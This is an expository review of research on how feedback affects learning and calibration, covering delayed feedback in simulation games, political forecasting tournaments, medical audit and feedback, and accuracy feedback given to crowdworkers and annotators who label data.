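If Maddox and colleagues are right, skills that people can't put into words should need the quickest feedback. This is hard to square with the neonatal nurses, who couldn't say how they recognised sick infants, yet blood tests take far longer than ten seconds. But a nurse can think back to the infant when the result arrives, unlike a person in the laboratory task, who has sorted hundreds of near-identical stripes and cannot recall any one of them. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the harm of a delay when cases are memorable.

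Berndt Brehmer, who had earlier stressed the role of chance in explaining why people learn little from outcomes, later studied delay with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief who sends out units from a command post, and the fires keep spreading while she decides. Much more of the forest burned when the units' reports reached her late. Participants could have compensated by letting the units act on their own judgment but seldom did, and many thought the units were slow to obey.

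That mistake is easy to make because different kinds of delay look alike from the command post. A unit may be slow to start, it may start at once but take a long time to put the fire out, or its report may be late. In each case the chief gives an order and for a while nothing seems to happen. She needs more information to tell these delays apart, and the best response depends on which one it is. If units are slow, she needs to give orders earlier, whereas late reports mean that her map is out of date.

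In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Ernst Diehl (1989) tested what happens when people know the delay in advance. Students adjusted a factory's production over 30 rounds to keep its inventory on target. Part of the sales followed a random path, and the rest depended on the student's own production, so making more could raise or lower sales. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and whether it appeared at once, after two rounds or after four, and told the students its strength and delay before each run.

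He scored each run by dividing the lowest possible cost by the student's cost, so a perfect run scored 1. Runs without a side effect averaged 0.70. Weak side effects lowered the average to about 0.6 and strong ones to about 0.48, whether they raised or lowered sales. The length of the delay made no measurable difference. But only nine students finished, and the harm from side effects that raised sales was borderline statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay.

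Diehl and Sterman (1995) then ran a fuller experiment, reported in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, and found that longer delays and stronger side effects both made people do worse. In the hardest conditions, participants often did no better than if they had left production alone. They knew how the system worked but seem to have been unable to work out what its structure implied. Most other studies of delay in simulation games have also found that it harms performance.

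People make similar errors even when there is no delay and nothing to control. Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed well-educated adults a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Almost everyone could say when the most people entered. Fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Many picked the minute with the most arrivals or the largest gap between arrivals and departures. They assumed that the number in the store rises and falls with the flow of people through the door.

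Cronin and colleagues found that difficulty reading graphs, unfamiliar settings and lack of motivation did not explain people's errors about accumulation. Helen Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) later found that people did better when the question and display drew attention to the overall pattern instead of single points, so the errors are partly due to presentation. Still, a player who misunderstands how stock builds up will draw the wrong lesson from experience, even with a complete record of her orders and deliveries.

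### Practice and aids

People do improve at these tasks with practice. Diehl's students got better over their 13 runs, and he had to remove that improvement from his analysis before comparing the conditions. Gonzalez, Christian Lerch and Christian Lebiere (2003) proposed a theory of how this happens, based on people running a simulated water plant. In their theory, a beginner uses a rule of thumb and stores each situation, what she did and how it turned out. When she meets a similar situation, she recalls what she did in the ones most like it and favours whatever worked best. The theory resembles Simon's account of intuition as recognition, but adds that results keep revising the value of each memory.

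On this account, a player can revise the right memory only if she knows which choice produced the result. Late results make this harder to know. In week 7, for example, any of four choices could have produced the first wholesaler's result. Doctors would face the same uncertainty if hospital patients got worse months after following several pieces of advice, some of it perhaps from a chatbot. Practice in one game may also fail to transfer to another, since an ordering rule that works when suppliers deliver the next day causes large swings when they take a month.

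*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* goes further, claiming in its title that delays can also lead learners to settle on an inferior strategy. For example, investment in training costs money immediately and pays back later, so a manager who judges it after one quarter will cut it and never see the return. Repeating this decision would reinforce the mistake.

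Researchers have tried several aids, with uneven results:

| Aid | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showing beer game players everyone's stock in real time | Orders became much steadier at the stages furthest from customers, but hardly changed at the nearest ones |
| Presenting results in a different format | People could name the features that made the task hard but still could not cope with them |
| Letting players practise and then plan a strategy together | Orders became significantly steadier; training without communication did not achieve this |
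| Holding extra stock | Orders swung less |
| Showing beginners an expert's decisions | Performance improved, and stayed better after the examples stopped |

The finding about formats comes from *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), the one about joint planning from an experiment by Diana Wu and Elena Katok (2006), and the one about expert examples from a later study by Gonzalez. Gonzalez's participants who got only their own results did not improve in the same way. This fits the laboratory finding that explaining a task helps more than showing outcomes, although watching an expert also gives people good actions to copy, even if they don't understand them.

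Showing players the stock at every stage helped by giving factories early warning of a coming surge, but it didn't make anybody take into account the beer on order. In Sterman's version, players could already see most of the board and could keep written records of their orders.

Another aid is a computer that does part of the reasoning. Bois, in *Decision Support within Complex Systems*, tested this in an earlier game of Sterman's, in which one person with full information manages investment in a simulated economy. Bois notes that earlier attempts to reduce people's errors in such tasks had mixed results. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997, found that task complexity usually had a significant effect on performance, but no single measure of thinking or learning style explained the differences between people. Simplifying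 the task or shortening the delay therefore looks more promising than selecting people who are good at such problems.

### Other explanations, and real managers

The strongest criticism of Sterman's account is that players might order too much because they distrust their partners. A wholesaler who counts all the beer on order may still add a few cases if she expects the distributor to run out. Later experimenters tested this by keeping customer demand constant and telling every player so. Orders still oscillated and grew along the chain, which rules out surprise about demand as the cause. But the swings shrank when they reduced players' uncertainty about how their partners would behave. So some of the over-ordering that Sterman's rule attributes to forgetting beer already on order may be a precaution against shortages. Another re-analysis found that some players ordered extra when deliveries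 slowed, which made the shortage worse, even though the experiment gave them little reason to.

The single-player investment game in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) addresses part of this criticism, because each participant managed the whole economy alone and had no partners to distrust. The same kind of rule explained 85% of the variation in their decisions, and they too produced large cycles from a steady input and failed to allow for investments already under way. Distrust can't have caused those errors, though it may have contributed to similar ones in the beer game.

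Sterman's beer game sample included senior executives, but he pooled them with the students, so his figures don't show whether experience helped. Gary Bolton, Axel Ockenfels and Ulrich Thonemann (2012) compared the two groups on a simpler ordering task, in which the player must guess how many items will sell and can't keep the leftovers. Experienced purchasing managers, who presumably had years of feedback on such decisions, made the same kind of error as students, ordering too close to average demand. However, the task had no delays, and in the laboratory the managers lacked the colleagues and records they depend on at work.

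Sterman doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered and thought the problem arises between firms. Each property developer knows about her own half-built offices but not about her competitors', so all of them may build for the same shortage. He pointed out that markets with long delays and little knowledge of rivals' plans, such as commercial construction and machine tools, are among the least stable.

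American production figures for 1947 to 1987 show something like the beer game's pattern. Output typically strayed from its trend by about 6% for consumer goods and 10% for raw materials, with materials lagging behind. But firms that make no mistakes can also produce such swings, because they order in bulk to save on shipping, stock up during price promotions, and ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing. It's impossible to tell these reasons from misjudgment in national figures, so the games are better evidence of what people fail to learn. Because Sterman's players never stated how sure they were, the games show how delay affects skill but not whether people's confidence falls to match.

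## Programmes that give working experts their results

A few programmes have collected people's probability estimates on real questions for years and shown them their scores. The largest were forecasting tournaments about world politics. Hospitals and clinics have run many more trials of feedback, but mainly to change what doctors do rather than to improve their calibration.

### Tetlock's political experts

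Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* draws on Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) in putting the validity of long-term political forecasting near zero. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Tetlock's participants were some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions. Collins explains that Tetlock might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, and the expert rated the three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The project ran for almost 20 years.

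Cato Unbound reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock thinks that reviewers exaggerated the failure. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says that experts did better than chance but struggled to beat people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Accuracy fell as the events got further into the future. The main forecasts in Tetlock's book looked at most five years ahead, and it had no data on longer ones, so it could not show that forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead are worthless.

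Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report that Tetlock's experts were also overconfident, by 12 percentage points on average and by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts in their own fields. People who made short-term forecasts outside their fields were overconfident by only about 3 points. Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts had no rewards for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and no timely, clear feedback. The tournaments offered all four at once, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

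### A tournament with a running score

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, paid university teams to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project. After two years its forecasts were so much better than those of its four rivals that IARPA stopped funding the others.

The project's forecasters were volunteers, not professional analysts. It recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and paid them up to $250 a year. Their median age was 35, and 26% had doctorates. Most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. IARPA supplied the questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. It wanted questions with unambiguous answers and left out events that seemed less than 10% or more than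 90% likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most.

The scoring rule was Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question this is twice the score used so far, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives 25% to an event that happens scores 0.75² + 0.75², or 1.125. Her forecast stood until she changed it. The project averaged her score over the days her forecasts covered, which rewarded her for being right early. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters could see their average scores and their rank on a leaderboard, and the project updated both each time another question closed.

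Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was worst when they claimed certainty, which they did in about 8% of forecasts. These forecasts came true 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Claims of certainty made soon after a question opened were the least reliable.

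Moore and colleagues compare these volunteers with weather forecasters. The forecasters' Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13, and the volunteers' score in the last week of each question was 0.14. This comparison favours the volunteers, because the answer to a political question is often fairly clear a week before it closes. The volunteers' 2-point gap between confidence and accuracy is better evidence of calibration, and it is smaller than the gaps in the American forecasters' records from Great Falls and Seattle.

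### Training, practice and selection

The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or none.

| Condition | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

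An hour of online training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. Teams' effect on overconfidence is less certain, because the difference between 4.3 and 2.8 points could be due to chance. The training told people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for overconfidence. It also included a quiz on which people stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been. The experiment can't separate the effect of this small amount of calibration feedback from the effect of the advice.

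Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournaments for a fourth year and found that training improved Brier scores every year, by between 6% and 12%. In the second year, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39. These figures cover only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions, so they leave out those who lost interest early. In the fourth year, trained forecasters were asked to tick which of the principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when they relied on comparisons with similar past events and less accurate when they relied on a review of earlier mistakes, but Chang and colleagues suspect that people mostly did such reviews after doing badly.

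Experience made much less difference than training. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans of the first year both averaged 0.39. In the third year, the untrained veterans averaged 0.36, slightly worse than the newcomers' 0.33. Moore and colleagues also found that people in their third year of forecasting were no better calibrated than people in their first. Their evidence on change within a single year is unclear, because they report in one place that calibration improved between the start and end of a tournament year and in another that they found no such improvement.

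Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and they treat this as a benefit of practice. It may have little to do with learning, because someone who returns to a question every week picks up the latest news and is probably careful in other ways.

The forecasters were also well calibrated almost from the beginning. In the first month of the first year, they were 59% sure on average and right 57% of the time. They could have seen few scores, if any, by then, so feedback on the tournament questions can't explain much of their early calibration. The volunteers may have been unusually careful people. They also knew the project would score them, and they had to give a probability for every possible outcome, a method that has produced better calibration in other research. People working alone could skip a question and receive the median score,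 which encouraged them to answer only those they thought they could forecast better than most.

Everyone in the tournament saw scores, so there was no comparison group without them. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback mattered and may have helped the effects of training last. They may be right, but this kind of feedback made it hard for forecasters to improve their own calibration, because a forecaster can't tell from a Brier score of 0.38 and a place on a leaderboard whether she is overconfident or underconfident.

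Even a proper tally would have helped little, because the average forecaster answered only 65 questions. If she is right about 61% of the time, luck will typically move her success rate over that many questions by 6 points in either direction, so she could not detect that she was overconfident by 4 points. She would need roughly 500 questions, and IARPA's list had produced only 344 answers after three years. The researchers could see the error because they had thousands of people's forecasts, and they could teach newcomers about it in an hour. This may be why training helped forecasters and another year of seeing their own results did not.

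Outcomes are also useful for choosing people. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's win to its training, its teams and prediction markets, its formulas for combining forecasts, and its practice of moving the best performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock, the project combined forecasts partly by giving the best individuals extra weight and pushing the group's average towards 0 or 100%. The average was pushed because, if many people with different information each put the chance at around 66%, the true chance is probably higher. Neither method required any forecaster to get better. Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their analysis, so selection of the elite teams doesn't account for the calibration figures.

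### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The tournament shows that people can forecast politics with some skill when the answer is months away, but it provides little evidence about long-term forecasts. Tetlock had asked experts for a few much longer-term forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. In both years he asked how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", since such things change slowly and have known causes. They counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally.

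The table uses the ordinary 0-to-1 Brier score and its three parts, averaged over the three time spans.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

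If these environments had no validity, resolution would be close to zero. Nuclear specialists' forecasts accounted for more than half of the uncertainty, about twice as much as those of non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes did no better than people from other fields, though both groups did better than a forecaster who knew the overall rate of border changes in advance and assigned it to every case. As forecasts reached further into the future, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

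The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom 4 and 11 were nuclear specialists. All the changes in nuclear status came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on how they rated those three. The reliability figures look excellent partly because people answered 0% about two thirds of the time and most of the events never happened. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule among their study's faults.

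Still, "near zero" seems too sweeping for all long-term political forecasts. It may be right for forecasts of who will be president in 25 years but wrong for forecasts of which countries will build a nuclear bomb. The specialists can't have gained their skill from feedback on their own 25-year forecasts, because nobody had yet received any. They presumably learned from the history of earlier weapons programmes, the kind of collective learning that Larrick and Feiler describe.

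Forecasters who are well calibrated on questions about short periods may not be well calibrated on questions about long ones. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in n periods is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A forecaster who rightly gives a border change 10% over five years should therefore give it 41% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. A forecaster could get years of feedback on five-year questions and still say 15% when asked about 25 years.

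### Audit and feedback in medicine

Health services have long used audit and feedback to show professionals their results. Someone measures how a doctor practises over some period, compares it with a standard and gives her the comparison. This is done partly because health professionals are poor at assessing their own performance, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, a review of the trials.

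The latest evidence comes from *Audit and feedback*, a Cochrane review of medical research that searched for studies up to June 2020 and found 292 randomised trials, four fifths of them mainly with physicians. In the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended standard by a median of 2.7 percentage points. So if 60 of 100 eligible patients would have received a recommended test anyway, about 63 would receive it after feedback. The middle half of the results ranged from no gain to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement. When the reviewers weighted the trials by size, the mean gain was 6.2 points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 8.2. They rated this evidence as moderately certain and considered 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

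Many of these gains are not due to feedback alone. More than half of the groups in the trials also received education, and some received reminders. Gains were larger where professionals had more room for improvement and where the programme included more kinds of help. The reviewers then allowed for both and looked at the design of the feedback. It worked better under these conditions:

- The data described the individual and not her whole team.
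- It compared her with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all her peers made no clear difference.
- It came from a respected colleague she already knew.
- It allowed for discussion, and wasn't only a lecture or a written report.
- It came with an action plan and help in carrying it out.

These comparisons are less secure than the overall result because the trials differ in many other ways. For example, the previous Cochrane review, which covered 140 trials, found larger effects when professionals received feedback more than once, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, a study of British audits. The new review found smaller effects with repeated feedback, perhaps because organisers repeat feedback mostly where habits are hard to change. The median gain has also fallen with each of these reviews,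 from 7 points in 2003 to 4.3 and then 2.7. Newer trials may start from better practice, or early trials may have been more likely to be published if they succeeded.

Audit and feedback differs from outcome feedback in the sense used so far. Most of the trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests. A doctor who learns that she gives antibiotics to 40% of her coughing patients, against 20% at the best clinics, doesn't learn which patients had pneumonia. She can change her prescribing without changing her probability estimates. Suppose she always estimates the chance of pneumonia at three times its true value, and that she should treat anyone whose true chance is above 10%. If she treats everyone she rates above 10%, she treats many people whose true chance is only 4% or 5%. After the feedback she might start treating only patients she rates above 30%. She would then treat exactly the right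 people, and an audit would record a complete success, but she would still tell a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia that it was 60%.

For many purposes, only the better decisions matter. But the uncorrected probabilities do harm when someone else relies on them, such as a colleague who takes over the patient or a patient weighing a drug's side effects.

### Telling doctors how their cases ended

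To report outcomes, a programme would have to follow patients after they leave the doctor's care. Mammography comes closest to doing this routinely. Rules under the US Mammography Quality Standards Act require screening centres to follow up women whose mammograms looked suspicious and to compare the biopsy results with the radiologists' readings. American radiologists also grade mammograms by how likely cancer is, and the grade "probably benign" means a chance of no more than 2%. Counting the cancers later found in each grade would give radiologists calibration feedback.

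This feedback is selective, however, because women with clear mammograms don't have biopsies. A radiologist learns quickly about her false alarms, but she learns about a missed cancer only if it is diagnosed later and reported to the centre.

She also sees few cancers. Suppose she reads 2,000 mammograms a year, ten of the women have cancer, and she finds 80% of such cancers in the long run. By chance alone, she would find six or fewer of the ten in about one year in eight. A supervisor who criticised her after such a year would often be blaming her for bad luck. Even after ten years and 100 cancers, her measured detection rate would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Pooling the department's readings gives a more reliable figure, but it can show only the errors that colleagues share, and in the Cochrane trials team data changed practice less than individual data did.

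An emergency physician's patients go home or to another ward, so what she learns about them depends on how the hospital collects and reports their outcomes. Suppose she sends home 400 patients with chest pain in a year, giving each a 2% chance of a heart attack within a month, and six have one. If four return to her hospital and two go elsewhere, her hospital's tally shows four heart attacks where she expected eight. Her estimates then look twice as high as they should be, when they were only a third too high. If the hospital instead telephones her about each patient who returns, she hears about the four heart attacks and none of the 394 patients who were fine, and she may start admitting people who don't need it. Both programmes give her accurate information about the cases they cover, but she needs to hear about every patient she judged, including those who had no heart attack.

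### Why experts avoid a score

A tournament question has to be clear enough that nobody can argue about the answer, but everyday forecasts are seldom that clear. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too vaguely worded to say whether they had come true. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected. Tetlock had a similar difficulty with his nuclear question. Israel had the bomb but had never announced it, so he had to ask about official declarations backed by a test.

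An expert whose forecast fails can also say that it nearly came true. Tetlock and colleagues tested this excuse by rescoring the 1997 forecasts as though events had gone differently. The specialists' lead over the other forecasters would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon by 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The excuse may sometimes be fair, but somebody has to decide which near misses count, and an expert judging her own record will be tempted to choose the ones that help her.

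Experts can't be scored if they won't give numbers. Moore and colleagues suggest that intelligence analysts who expect politicians to blame them may not want to make testable forecasts. They argue that a record would protect a good analyst, because she could answer criticism of one failure with her results over hundreds of forecasts. That works only if her superiors judge her on the whole record. The analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied did give numbers, but the researchers scored the forecasts afterwards, so the unit's good record isn't evidence of the effect of regular scoring.

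In the 2015 talk, a questioner asked Tetlock how likely American intelligence agencies were to learn from the tournament. He gave a 70% chance that within ten years national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. The ten years have passed, but most of those estimates are classified, so few people outside the agencies could check his forecast.

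## Accuracy feedback to crowdworkers and expert annotators

Intelligence analysts can avoid being scored by not giving numbers, but people who label data for a living usually can't. The companies that pay them mix in gold questions, which have known answers, to check the workers and sometimes to teach them. The workers do small tasks, such as deciding whether a search result fits the search or outlining a rash in a photograph, often to produce training data for AI systems. Many are crowdworkers, who find these tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

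For a worker, seeing a gold answer is much like learning the outcome of a forecast, except that somebody chose the answer in advance. That answer may record a fact, as when a mole is labeled cancerous because of a biopsy, or a company's rule, as when a search result is labeled a poor match because the company defines matches narrowly.

### How platforms tell workers they were wrong

Workers on these sites have often learned very little about their accuracy. When Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, looked at the main sites, most workers found out only whether the requester (the person or company that posted the task) had accepted their work, often days later. Some requesters tell them more, in several ways:

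- **Gold answers.** A worker who gets a gold question wrong sees the right answer, sometimes with a reason. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a system with one such question for every four.
- **Qualification rounds.** Workers must pass a set of gold questions before they can start.
- **Running scores.** The site tells each worker how accurate she has been on gold questions, and may block her if she does badly.
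- **Rankings.** Contests compare workers and pay prizes to the best.
- **Reviewers' comments.** Someone reads the work and suggests changes.

Annotators' comments can also help the requester. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes two groups of annotators who wrote conversations with AI systems that look things up in documents. In-house annotators could message the researchers and met them every week, while outside annotators had no such contact. The researchers used the in-house annotators' comments to improve the outside annotators' tutorials and guidelines, but got no feedback from the outside annotators on the quality of the tutorials. The two groups also had different training materials, so comparing their work can't isolate the effect of the meetings.

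### Why labels may improve after feedback

If labels get better after a company introduces feedback, the workers may have learned the task. Careless workers may instead have quit, or started trying harder because someone was checking. Or the workers may have learned the company's conventions, such as how to label borderline cases.

Departures alone can raise average accuracy substantially. Suppose 50 careful workers get 90% of their labels right and 50 careless ones get 60%, for an average of 75%. If feedback leads 40 of the careless workers to quit, the remaining 60 will average 85%, although nobody has learned anything. The table shows how to distinguish the explanations.

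| What happened | Each worker's accuracy | After feedback and checks stop | Accuracy against answers the requester didn't choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers learned the task | Rises | Mostly stays up | Rises |
| Careless workers left | Doesn't change | Group average stays up unless they return | Group average rises |
| Workers tried harder | Rises | Falls back | Rises |
| Workers learned the requester's conventions | Rises | Mostly stays up | May not change |

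To use these differences, an experimenter must randomly assign feedback, track everyone who quits, and retest the workers after the feedback ends. She could also tell one group that she is checking their answers but never show them the results, which would separate effort from learning. Separating the task from the conventions requires an independent source of truth, such as a biopsy. Few experiments have done more than one or two of these things.

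### Training questions that teach workers what to expect

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) found in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* that the choice of gold questions, whose answers are already known, changed how people labelled. Workers judged whether an online shop's search results matched what a customer was probably looking for. Someone who searches for "iphone" probably wants a phone, so a phone case counts as "not matching". Workers had to get through 20 training questions and then got five more for every 20 ordinary ones. After a mistake, they saw the right answer and an explanation.

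About 83% of the ordinary results were "not matching". Le and colleagues randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the task, which differed in how many of the training answers were "not matching".

| Training answers that were "not matching" | Workers who passed training | Average accuracy | Share of non-matching results that workers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 of 26 | 69% | 70% |
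| 23% | 18 of 25 | 71% | 71% |
| 47% | 25 of 27 | 75% | 77% |
| 56% | 37 of 50 | 76% | 80% |
| 84% | 17 of 21 | 79% | 83% |

Workers who saw more non-matching results in training were more likely to label results "not matching" later. They had learned how common each answer was as well as what it meant. A doctor who x-rays only some of her patients can misjudge how common pneumonia is in the same way, because she too learns from a selected sample.

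Individual workers were most accurate with the mix closest to the real one, but even they did slightly worse than a worker who answered "not matching" every time. Such a worker would be about 83% accurate but useless to the shop, because she would never find a match. The requester also wanted to combine several workers' answers. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time with the 47% mix and about 85% with the 84% mix. Le and colleagues suggest that workers who expect one answer miss the exceptions. If they all expect the same answer, voting can't correct the error.

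Each mix ran only once, with between 17 and 37 qualified workers, so the gap of nearly 3 points between the two votes is weak evidence for balanced training. The steady trend among individuals is more convincing. Because every group got feedback, the experiment can't show how much feedback helped overall. Much of the quality control came from losing workers, since more than half of the 255 either never did the training or failed it.

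### Checking one's own work

Dow and colleagues compared expert review with self-assessment, which is much cheaper. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to write reviews of six products the workers owned. One group only wrote the reviews. A second group also ticked statements on a checklist after each review, such as "I compared this product to others". For a third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. The expert rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group had written it.

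| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change with each further review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 (borderline) |
| Workers who submitted reviews | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Workers in the analysis | 49 | 20 | 36 |

Workers who received either kind of feedback wrote better reviews than those who received none, and the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. But the last two rows make it hard to say why feedback groups did better. Dow and colleagues excluded workers who had copied their reviews from elsewhere or whose reviews the expert couldn't assess in time. They also excluded 25 people who quit early from the two feedback groups, but nobody from the no-feedback group for that reason. If early quitters write worse reviews, removing them from only two groups would make feedback look more effective than it was. Dow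 and colleagues acknowledge that poor workers may have left when they realised that someone would assess them.

The steady improvement in the self-assessment group is harder to attribute to workers dropping out. Greater effort doesn't easily explain it either, because that group spent no longer on its original reviews than the group without feedback. The workers may have learned to meet the checklist's criteria. Ratings of the reviews by other paid crowdworkers did not differ significantly between the groups. A product review has no correct answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the workers' writing got better or only closer to one expert's taste.

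### Teaching people to classify

*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) tested a program that picks examples for teaching workers to classify animal photographs, a task with correct answers. The program assumes that each worker starts with their own rule, such as "butterflies are colourful", and chooses examples likely to move them away from wrong rules. It begins with easy examples and moves on to harder ones.

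In the experiments, 300 workers learned to tell butterflies from moths, 520 to recognise an endangered woodpecker, and 780 to separate two invented insects. They then classified 10 or 16 new pictures without feedback. In all three tasks, workers taught by the program made fewer errors than untaught workers, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the choice of examples matters is weaker, because the program's advantage over random examples was only borderline significant for the insects and just short of significance for the woodpeckers.

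Feedback had stopped before the test, so the taught workers must have remembered something. Every group could win the same bonus for good work, which makes differences in effort a less likely explanation. For the butterflies and woodpeckers, the workers were learning biology rather than a requester's convention. For the invented insects, there was no such distinction, because the researchers' definition was the only truth.

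A few examples can be enough to raise accuracy. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) reports that ten training questions with the answers shown raised workers' average accuracy from 55% to 79% on one task and from 65% to 85% on another. These averages cover all the workers, so the gain didn't come from bad workers leaving. Fischhoff and Slovic's volunteers learned equally fast when the rule was simple, but learned almost nothing when it wasn't.

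### Immediate correction in language annotation

Training can make an even larger difference when the requester's conventions are complicated. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) had workers mark information about people and places in sentences, such as where somebody was born or lived. Workers first took a tutorial that corrected each mistake immediately and made them fix it before continuing. They then answered five gold questions with feedback, and those who failed most of them had to leave. Later gold questions came without feedback, and the site removed anyone who got fewer than 80% of the last ten right.

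Another team had already paid crowdworkers to label the same 10,000 sentences, using hidden gold questions and a majority vote of five workers. Liu and colleagues checked 200 sentences from each set of labels. Of the facts their workers marked, 77% were correct, compared with 50% in the earlier labels. Their workers also found 78% of the facts in the sentences, compared with 70% in the earlier labels.

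Part of this gain must come from workers learning conventions. Liu and colleagues' tutorial taught the official guidelines of a software competition, and they counted a label as correct if it followed them. Under these guidelines, a sentence saying that someone works in a city doesn't show that he lives there. A worker who didn't know this rule might sensibly guess that he does, and would be marked wrong. This wasn't a drawback for Liu and colleagues, who wanted to train software for that competition. The study also combined the tutorial with correction and screening, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

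### Medical images

Two studies used DiagnosUs, an app that runs contests in labelling medical images, with leaderboards and cash prizes. McNeil, Parks and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, asked people without training in the disease to outline skin affected by a complication of bone marrow transplants. All 291 raters practised on eight images and saw an expert's outline for each. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see the expert's outline for one image in four or one in fourteen. The raters did not know that there were two groups.

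The researchers combined 17 people's outlines for each image by majority vote. The group with more feedback misjudged the area of affected skin by 9% of the skin in the picture, and the group with less by 11%. Adding more raters to the low-feedback group didn't close the gap, but using only its five most reliable raters for each image did. Selecting good raters worked as well as giving everybody three and a half times as much feedback, though the researchers still needed expert outlines to identify the reliable ones.

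This looks like an effect of learning, but McNeil and colleagues found no sign that raters improved over time. Among the 37 raters who had outlined at least 100 affected images for which nobody saw the answer, errors stayed about the same from the first 20 images to the last. Perhaps people learned all they could from the practice images and the first few corrections. The experiment also can't rule out that frequent corrections kept them attentive without teaching them anything.

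Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, reported learning among 426 users who sorted ultrasound clips by whether they showed bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, and whether the streaks were separate or merged. Users saw the accepted answer for some clips straight after judging them. Their agreement with the majority of six experts rose to about 80% after some 75 test clips. But the study had no group without feedback, and the later averages leave out users who had already stopped. If the least accurate users stopped first, the average would have risen even if nobody improved.

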